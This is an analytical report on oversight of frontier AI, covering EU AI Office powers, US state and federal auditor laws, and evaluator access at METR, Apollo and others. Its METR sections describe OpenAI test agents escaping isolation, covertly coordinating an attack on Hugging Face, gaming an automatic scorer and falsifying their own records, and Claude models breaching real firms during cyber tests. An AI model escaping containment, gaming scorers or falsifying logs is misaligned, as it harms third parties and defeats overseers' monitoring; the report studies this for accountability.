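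It is harder to establish how many people the Office has to carry out such an evaluation. When the Commission set up the Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, but that total included lawyers, economists and administrators. In its guidance on the August changes, the Commission said the Office had "established the structures and competencies needed" to use its powers, but did not say how many of its staff could test a frontier model. By comparison, AISI has more than 100 technical staff. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission was still building secure environments for its own tests in September, so it probably could not yet have examined a leading model's weights safely by itself.

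### Are powers without testers empty?

Sceptics would say that developers have little to fear from an office that can demand a model but can't do much with it, and the unfinished test environments and modest tender support this view. The opposing view is that companies cooperate because the powers exist, so the Commission may rarely need to use them. The Office calls compliance talks its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for when talks fail. Its August requests about training data went to companies that had skipped those talks, which gives others a reason to attend.

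The record doesn't show how much of the cooperation is due to the law. Leading developers signed the Code and met the Office before August 2026, knowing that fines were coming. But several of them gave AISI access to unreleased models when Britain had no comparable law on the way. They may have wanted feedback or good relations with governments.

Both views hold for some of the powers but not for others, because the powers need different amounts of technical work:

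| Power | What the Commission needs in order to use it |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and answers | Lawyers, and enough expertise to ask good questions |
| Fine a refusal to answer or to give access | Proof that the company refused, intentionally or negligently |
| Require a developer to reduce a systemic risk | An evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern |
| Restrict or recall a model | No evaluation by law, but in practice evidence that would survive a challenge in court |
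| Keep a model off the market in an emergency | An apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage |

Lawyers can do a good deal of enforcement without a testing team. They can see that a training-data summary is missing, and a company that refuses access has broken the rules whatever its model can do. The Commission also has a record of fining large technology companies, so a developer would be unwise to assume that it won't use the AI Act. In July it imposed penalties of €890 million on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, etailment reports.

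The AI Office's powers are weakest when it disagrees with a developer about how dangerous a model is. If a company reports that its model can't help with a biological weapon, officials who disagree need a test that shows it can, and they must be able to defend that test against the developer. Contractors can run the test, but Office staff still have to choose the contractor, judge the result and explain it in court.

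That may not take a very large team. Suppose the Office can examine two of every ten major models and each release has an equal, independent chance of selection. A developer that releases five models then has a

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

chance that the Office examines at least one of them. The prospect of a test can therefore influence how a company behaves even when most models escape it. The Act doesn't provide for purely random inspections, because the Office needs either inadequate information or a systemic risk to investigate. The second condition is fairly broad, though, and gives officials some freedom to choose.

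The Act applies only to models on the EU market, so more testers would not help with models that stay outside it, as Mythos 5.1 did at its launch. In September, the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU. An American developer that sells in Europe could also face conflicting orders if the EU demanded a model's weights and the US government used export controls to keep them in the country.

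## Illinois and California: private auditors under state law

On 6 July 2026 Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, whereas the European Commission itself chooses and pays any outside expert it wants to test a model. California and New York already had safety and transparency laws for these companies, but Illinois was the first state to require an audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). In September California enacted two laws about auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one.

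### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit duty to a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The company and its affiliates must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

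Each of these companies must publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping control. The plan must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects the model's weights and how it uses outside testers. The company must follow its plan, report on each new model by the time it is released, and regularly send the state a summary of any risk assessments of models it uses internally.

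The auditor checks whether the company did all this. An auditor could do so without running any evaluations, because the audit covers compliance with the Act. The Act lets the developer set its own danger thresholds, so a company that sets a lax threshold and follows it has complied.

Auditors might still need to test a model because of another rule, which bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer claims that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, the company's files may not show whether this is true. The Act entitles auditors to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, but it doesn't specify whether that includes the model with its safeguards off. The developer may also require them to read documents on its premises without taking notes or making copies.

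Illinois does not license auditors, but a firm needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result.

The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Some other parts of the Act, including whistleblower protections, start a year earlier, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

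### One audit from start to finish

Prairie AI, a hypothetical developer with $2 billion in revenue, asks three firms for audit proposals and hires the cheapest in February 2028. No official has to approve the choice. If the state later doubted the auditor's competence, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that Prairie had not had the audit the Act requires. The state would then need someone who can tell whether a safety auditor is competent or only appears to be.

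In its framework, Prairie promises to test the final version of every model before release. If a model completes more than 60% of a set of laboratory-planning tasks, Prairie will add safeguards before launching it. The auditor compares the test records with the release dates of three models and finds that Prairie kept its promise for two of them. For the third, Prairie tested a version from six weeks before the launch, which scored 52%, and then trained the model further without retesting it.

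Prairie says the extra training affected only the model's writing style. The auditor isn't sure and asks for a new test, and the released version scores 57%. That is still under the threshold, but by three points instead of eight. The auditor reports a material deviation from the framework and recommends a rule requiring a new test after any further training. The report, which the lead auditor signs, must also describe Prairie's internal controls, the auditor's methods, and any conflicts of interest among the staff who did the work.

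Prairie receives the full report and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the same redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. Prairie removes the scores, citing public safety. It has to describe and justify each redaction, but officials still learn only that it tested the wrong version. They don't learn how close the released version came to the limit. The scores alone probably would not help anyone make a weapon, but the state needs someone who can judge that to challenge the redaction.

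The agency and the Attorney General can ask to see the report, but the Act lets Prairie keep its redactions in that copy too. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps during a lawsuit.

A bad report carries no penalty of its own, but the Attorney General can sue Prairie for failing to follow its framework. Nobody else can sue under the Act. The penalty depends on the violation's severity, up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. To argue for a large penalty, the state has to explain why the missed test mattered even though the released model turned out to be under the threshold. This is the third point at which the state needs its own technical skill. The Act doesn't let officials order another test, delay a release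 or withdraw a model.

These fines are small. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the lowest that the Act covers, the maximum first fine equals

$1 million ÷ $500 million × 365 ≈ 0.7 days

of revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit, the kind in which auditors repeat some of a company's own tests, would cost $1 million or more. A developer that skipped its first Illinois audit could therefore pay no more in fines than a thorough audit would have cost. It would also face a public lawsuit and a higher limit the next time, which would probably worry it more than the first fine.

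Illinois has a way to pay for the expertise it needs, because the Act makes developers cover the cost of administering it. If the agency hired four specialists at $300,000 each and six developers shared the bill equally, each would pay

4 × $300,000 ÷ 6 = $200,000

a year. That is little for companies of this size, and four good people could read every report closely. They would still be reading redacted copies.

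### California's rules for auditors

California's SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. Legislators replaced its contents with a plan for AI and later dropped much of that plan, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. At first, the state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, much like the private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose. A developer could have used certification as a defence if sued over harm caused by a certified model. The next version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. A later version dropped the presumption and replaced the certifiers with "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) under a new state commission.

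The final law drops the commission too. It gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs, which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must disclose the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also set out procedures for suspending an IVO over conflicts of interest, poor documentation or weak cybersecurity. As in Illinois, the company being assessed can pay the auditor, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result.

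The law states that no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in California. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit to a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. That gives developers a modest reason to commission an audit, and customers or insurers may give them others.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of an AI company's compliance with state law without registering. According to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not assess their own work and must keep their evidence for at least ten years. They can't staff an audit with anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the past 12 months. Their reports must state what they could not examine, which would expose a developer that withheld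 access. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, after giving notice and a chance to fix the violation.

To register, auditors send the agency their contact details, a description of their services and a standard operating procedure. The law doesn't require officials to test their skill first. Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their own profession's standards. Legislators also relaxed an earlier version's ban on auditors joining a client within 12 months of finishing its audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are working on the audit.

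Illinois thus requires audits without approving the auditors, while California approves auditors but leaves audits voluntary. The Illinois Attorney General might accept a California designation as evidence of an auditor's competence. But California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois audit duty begins, and its registry can open up to a year later, so the first Illinois auditors will probably start before any IVO exists.

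### The federal draft

The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in June 2026, would combine compulsory audits with licensed auditors. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, CAISI would license IVOs and every large developer would have to retain one. The IVO would check whether the developer follows its framework, as in Illinois, but also whether the framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, so a developer whose framework sets a lax threshold could fail.

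IVOs would send their reports to CAISI and could refer violations to the federal Attorney General or to state attorneys general who opt in. The summary doesn't describe any power for an IVO to order changes itself. Fines for breaking the draft's transparency rules could reach $1 million a day, and prosecutors could ask a court for an injunction.

CAISI could revoke an IVO's licence for a serious loss of independence or for obsolete methods, but nobody could sue an IVO over losses from a model it had audited. This protection might draw more firms into a small market, but it also removes one of the main reasons for an auditor to be careful. Brundage and colleagues want governments to punish negligent audits, which under the federal draft would depend heavily on CAISI's ability to recognise them.

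| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must large developers have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | Yes |
| Who approves the auditor? | Nobody | The state designates IVOs and registers auditors | CAISI licenses IVOs |
| Who hires the auditor? | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer |
| What does the auditor assess? | Compliance with the Act and the developer's framework | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Compliance, and whether the framework is good enough |
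| Who receives the report? | The developer; officials and the public get redacted copies | The developer | CAISI, and state attorneys general who opt in |

For three years, the federal draft would override state laws aimed specifically at AI model development. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, says the draft would "federalize" SB 315 and California's and New York's frontier laws, turning the main state duties into national ones that state attorneys general could still enforce.

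The draft had critics in both parties. Republican congressman Chip Roy called federal pre-emption of state laws a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said the draft fell short of what was needed, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

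In anticipation of a federal law, the Illinois legislature let developers comply with its Act by following federal rules instead, but only if those rules require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. This clause would not preserve the audit requirement if Congress overrode state laws without replacing them.

### Speed, scale and public hiring

Supporters of private auditing expect it to move faster than a public agency. Trahan's office calls private IVOs "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and expects them to use the same kinds of technology as the companies they audit. A private firm can hire and change its methods without waiting for a budget vote. But under the draft, CAISI, a public body, would have to notice when an IVO's methods had become obsolete, so a slow CAISI would still delay the system. The sponsors seem to recognise this, because they would let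 CAISI pay technical experts above the normal federal scale.

State audits can also have a wide reach without much public hiring. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer the same models across the country. Levi and colleagues see Illinois as adding to a patchwork of state laws. For audits, Davis Wright Tremaine's view seems right for now. Only one of the three states requires an audit, so developers face no conflicting audit duties, and officials elsewhere can read the reports online. Conflicts could arise if a second state adopted different requirements.

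Before signing the bill, Pritzker said that Congress and the president ought to pass similar laws, but that many of them were "captive to special interests" that profit from the lack of regulation, according to Capitol News Illinois.

The Illinois law also gives private auditors the right to see a developer's files, but only after the developer hires them. The most demanding auditor may therefore never get that access.

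### Auditor shopping and thin standards

The Institute for Law and AI objects to developers selecting and paying their own verifiers, and its objection applies directly to Illinois. A developer can't pay an auditor more for a favourable report, but auditors know it can hire a different firm next year. Factory inspectors who depend on their clients for repeat business face the same pressure.

The auditor's report is public, names the staff involved unless the developer redacts them, and carries the lead auditor's signature. These requirements should deter an obviously lenient report, but they won't do much about an auditor who asks fewer questions, because readers can't see what the auditor didn't look for. Illinois could weaken the incentive to go easy on developers by having the agency assign an auditor from an approved list while the developer still pays, though officials would then have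 to decide who belongs on the list.

Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Unlike financial auditors, auditors of frontier AI have few detailed standards of this kind, so two competent firms could reasonably disagree about whether Prairie's missed test was a material deviation. Prairie would have reason to prefer the more lenient firm. The usual objection to writing technical tests into law is that the legislature would soon have to rewrite them. An agency could instead publish standards and update them every year, and California has given an agency part of that job.

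Critics also point to industry's part in the bills. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers, was the official source of SB 813, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The X Radio reported that late amendments in Illinois addressed concerns about auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of company secrets. These concerns came from Anthropic, the group Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency. Lawmakers also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits. Both changes help developers, regardless of who requested them.

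In California, at least, the industry's supporters did not get everything they wanted. SB 813 lost its protection against lawsuits, which would have been the most valuable part for developers, well before the Assembly approved the bill 67 to 6. Clearer rules on who may audit can also serve the public, even when an AI company has asked for them.

### Are there enough auditors?

Nobody has published a count of people who could do this work well, and the number needed depends on how deep the audits go. If eight developers qualify in Illinois and each audit occupies 12 specialists for six months, the audits take 48 person-years a year, nearly half as many people as AISI's whole technical staff. If each audit instead takes three specialists six weeks, the total is

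8 × 3 × (6 ÷ 52) ≈ 3 person-years.

Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, the Illinois law makes no exception for a developer that can't find an auditor, and it sets no minimum depth for an audit. A shortage of auditors is therefore more likely to lead to shallow audits than to missing ones, and shallow audits are harder for the state to spot.

Independence rules further reduce the supply of auditors. People who have recently run safety tests at a frontier developer are among the best qualified to audit one, but California's 12-month rule keeps them from the work they know best. An evaluator that helped build a developer's safety tests also can't audit those tests. Both rules are sensible, but they will make qualified auditors harder to find until more people learn to do this work outside the companies.

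Accounting firms could fill some of the gap. They know how to check records and controls, which is much of what the Illinois audit involves, and the Act lets a firm qualify partly through experience hiring specialist contractors. A large accounting firm could sell the audit and pay a small evaluator to examine the technical evidence. The person best able to judge whether a model is dangerous would then work for a subcontractor of a firm the developer had chosen. State officials would read a redacted copy of the result.

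## METR and other evaluators who work by a company's invitation

Until the Illinois audit duty begins in 2028, American AI companies decide which private evaluators to give access to and on what terms. The best documented of these evaluators is METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It publishes many of the conditions it works under, including some it would like to change.

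### Money, access and the word "audit"

METR's funding comes mainly from donations by foundations and individuals. AISI also funds it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office on loss of control. METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It accepts free use of the companies' models, however, and one investigation in 2026 used about $400,000 worth. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an entire audit at the lowest level might cost as much.

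Other evaluators have closer commercial ties to the companies. Irregular runs cybersecurity tests under contract, and Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluations. Most of the small evaluators are non-profits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field still needs a viable business model.

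In a statement from the time, METR called its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude "informal pilots of what an audit might involve" and denied that they were audits. Under its confidentiality agreements, METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. It had access to several early versions of GPT-4 but not the one OpenAI released, and it could not train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. METR said it wanted to design tests that anyone could run, including governments.

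METR's access has since improved. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the companies' own agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down.

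The four companies had no right to approve that report, but they could redact their own non-public information. METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to the conclusions. A company could also withdraw without this being disclosed at any point before it approved the use of that information, so it could have read METR's private report on it and then withdrawn. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company did so. METR admitted that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, partly because it depends on good relations with developers. It wrote that the exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

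METR has seen more when reviewing a single document. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic showed METR five passages cut from the public version of a risk report and a draft of the company's internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. This is closer to auditing than the GPT-4 tests were, because METR was examining the company's claims as well as its model.

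### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their isolated environments and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, to study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigation's findings and methods.

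Three investigators agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and began work on its premises that evening, expecting to need two days. Their first report raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, so the company invited them back for two days in early August. After their second report listed gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back for two more. They published on 26 August, after six days on site.

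The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, what they did and in what order, their reasoning, any attempts at concealment, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators could not look into how training had produced that behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern, although METR had recently argued that an investigation of this kind could cover both. They also could not examine the extent of the security breach or the quality of OpenAI's response.

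On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI gave them nearly 1,200, including those of every agent that a simple search linked to the main message board the agents had used. Allowing for overlap, the two sets came to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The extra visits changed their understanding. Until the third, they had thought that the name of an agent coordinating much of the work referred to a phase of one of its projects.

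About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had started with tasks that faults in the test made impossible. They were trying to trick the automatic scorer into passing them, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. They also wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their records to check how they had solved each task, so hundreds of agents worked on ways around this nonexistent check, including falsifying their own records. Some succeeded on a small scale, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries.

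OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* drew on this work and covered some matters that METR's team could not. For instance, the agents had gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But the commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complained that OpenAI's report contained essentially none of the models' reasoning in their own words. METR's report quotes that reasoning at length, so readers can see why agents joined an attack that they recognised as outside their task. Knowing why helps with prevention, because guarding the answers more closely would not have stopped agents that were trying to fool the scorer.

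OpenAI did not let the investigators run the internal model that had led the attack or analyse its training data. It had cut off access to the model, reportedly for its own researchers too. The investigators could request data but not search OpenAI's systems for it. They also could not rule out that agents had altered some of the records, since the agents gained more control over OpenAI's systems before the company copied the message board. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

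Even the material they had was too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. If each of the 1,300 had been only one million tokens long, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed

1,300 × 750,000 ÷ 250 = 3.9 million minutes,

which is more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These made mistakes that the humans did not catch for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Sol was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but weren't confident that they would have. A government institute with the same files would have had the same problem, unless OpenAI had let it analyse them with a rival's model.

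OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. It also acknowledged that some of its drafting decisions reflected a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

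At about the same time, METR and Redwood each had one researcher review OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new flaws, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary. The reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

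### When a contractor runs the test

Anthropic's Claude models broke into real companies during cybersecurity tests, which shows what can go wrong when a developer and a contractor run a test together. The test environment of Anthropic's partner, Irregular, had been left connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the misconfigured tests dated back to April. Anthropic disclosed the intrusions at the end of July, so some of them may have gone unnoticed for months.

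When two organisations share a test, each can easily assume that the other has checked whether the simulated network connects to the real internet. The one that builds the network is best placed to notice a connection, while the one that can read the model's actions may be the first to see that a target is real, so someone has to combine what they each know. The companies whose systems the models entered had no contract with either organisation.

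A public body that subcontracts a test stays responsible for it, so its contract should name who checks the isolation before each run, who can stop the run, and who tells the victims if something goes wrong. Officials also need to know who else uses the contractor's environments, because one faulty design could affect several clients at once. Irregular, for example, has also worked with OpenAI and AISI.

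METR was investigating Anthropic's incidents by early October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An independent investigator is particularly useful here because Anthropic and its contractor each have a reason to blame the other.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The summer's incidents happened during development, well before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught them. A company may use a dangerous model internally for months before selling it, and the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testing the model doesn't reveal. Apollo, a private evaluator that studies whether models could secretly work against their developers, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

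Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to such "embedded evaluators" on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI. On 29 September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which President Trump encouraged them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", CNBC reports. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force of its own. CNBC found that the plans did not specify who would pay the outsiders, what access they would have or whom they would report to. Because the accord says "auditor or evaluator", a company could keep its promise by commissioning a narrow test of one model, with no audit of its practices.

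Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Its six members have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but can't veto findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. METR's other staff have no access to the team's work, even if they work with Anthropic on other projects, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains.

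Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also pays Accenture for evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with it, although Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend on the company they evaluate for money or operations. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company, a standard Accenture would not meet.

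OpenAI took longer, signing agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The month before, it had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Under the agreements, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed this but compared it to contract work.

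Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

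Critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say these restrictions fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The critics have the stronger argument, since Altman had offered "employee-like access" and most employees can talk to their colleagues.

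| Work | What the evaluators could see | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four developers | Internal models and answers about their use | Redactions; silent withdrawal; no approval of the report |
| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, nine researchers | Scope; redaction of anything non-public |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Code, documents and some technical staff | Redactions that reviewers could not disclose; only a summary is public |
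| METR inside Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Limited access, for one chapter of a risk report | Approval before publication |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | Selected models, training records and approved staff | Confidentiality redactions; use of what staff say |

By early December, METR had been inside Anthropic for about seven weeks. In November it published the estimate of AI's effect on the company's research that Mowshowitz compared with Anthropic's own judgement. OpenAI's assessors had barely started by early December. If Apollo's four months began when OpenAI announced the agreements, they will end in mid-March 2027.

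### Substitutes for government testers, or suppliers?

Supporters of the voluntary approach can argue that it allows evaluators more access than government testing does. No published agreement gives AISI or CAISI a permanent team inside a developer that can see training and internal use as an employee would. If METR can see that much and publish its findings without a company veto, a government test shortly before release may seem to add little, at least on the risk of losing control of AI.

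But METR can't do this everywhere. Its website lists 25 technical staff besides its leaders, and six of its people are at Anthropic. Placing a team of that size in each of the four companies from its spring pilot would take

4 × 6 = 24 people,

which is nearly all of them, and would leave almost nobody to develop new tests. METR also concentrates on AI agents that escape control, and it lacks a state's classified intelligence.

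Evaluators who work by invitation can't examine a company that doesn't invite them. AISI could test Kimi K3 without its Chinese developer's cooperation because anyone can download the model, but outsiders can't see a closed model's training records unless the company agrees or a law requires it. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* asked for investigators with the same access as the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and suggested that the law should require this after sufficiently severe incidents if companies would not agree to it. METR's experience supports the idea, since its investigators needed three visits to get a reasonably full set of transcripts even from a company that was cooperating.

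Private evaluators supply governments with expertise. METR advises the AI Office, and AISI planned to have METR review AISI's July incident. AISI is also one of METR's funders, so public money can create a conflict of interest much as company money does. METR's policy is to disclose conflicts it can't remove, and AISI could help by letting METR publish without approval.

Governments may find the embedded teams most useful as a working model. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel isn't perfect. A bank doesn't choose its examiners or decide what they may publish. Still, Anthropic and METR have had to work out which files an outsider needs, which secrets to protect and how to argue about a redaction in public. The European Commission can already demand any access that a developer's own employees have, and it could start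 from METR's list.

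## Aircraft certification and factory audits: what happened when inspection was delegated

METR's team at Anthropic is made up of outsiders working inside the company. American aircraft certification has long relied on the reverse arrangement, in which a manufacturer's own employees check its designs on behalf of the regulator. The regulator approved Boeing's 737 MAX under this system, and two of the new planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own pollution auditors. When researchers and the regulator changed who picked and paid the auditors, false reports fell by about 80%.

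### Employees who certify for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify an American aircraft design before the aircraft can be sold or used in the United States. It doesn't have enough staff to check everything, and a manufacturer's engineers usually know a new product better than any official. The law therefore lets the FAA delegate checks, which it has done for more than 50 years. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate too.

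*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes the current programme. The FAA authorises a company, which forms a unit of its own employees. These "authorized representatives" inspect and test parts of a design and decide whether those parts meet the FAA's rules. The FAA is supposed to review their work, focusing on the greatest risks, before it issues the certificate.

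When the FAA created this programme in 2005, it meant company staff to handle well-understood, low-risk items so that officials could concentrate on new or safety-critical ones. According to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA increased the share of 737 MAX certification tasks it delegated to Boeing from 32% (28 of 87) in 2013 to 87% (79 of 91) by November 2016, four months before it approved the plane. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

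Which tasks the FAA delegated matters more than the share it delegated, and several investigations concluded that it delegated some tasks it should have kept. A high share doesn't prove that delegation is unsafe, since US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, on more than 10 million flights a year, and the FAA was delegating throughout. The committee investigated only Boeing's unit, so its findings may not hold for other manufacturers.

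### What the FAA did not know

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor that measured the plane's angle to the oncoming air. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings. Before the Lion Air crash in Indonesia, Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. On that flight, it pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to bring it back up.

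Boeing's authorized representatives knew several things about MCAS that the FAA did not. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the representatives knew about this test, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

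In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, presenting it as a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed with the plan. In 2015, a representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could cause trouble. In 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data and about MCAS activating repeatedly, both of which later contributed to the crashes. Boeing did not properly address the 2016 concerns, and the FAA did not hear about them.

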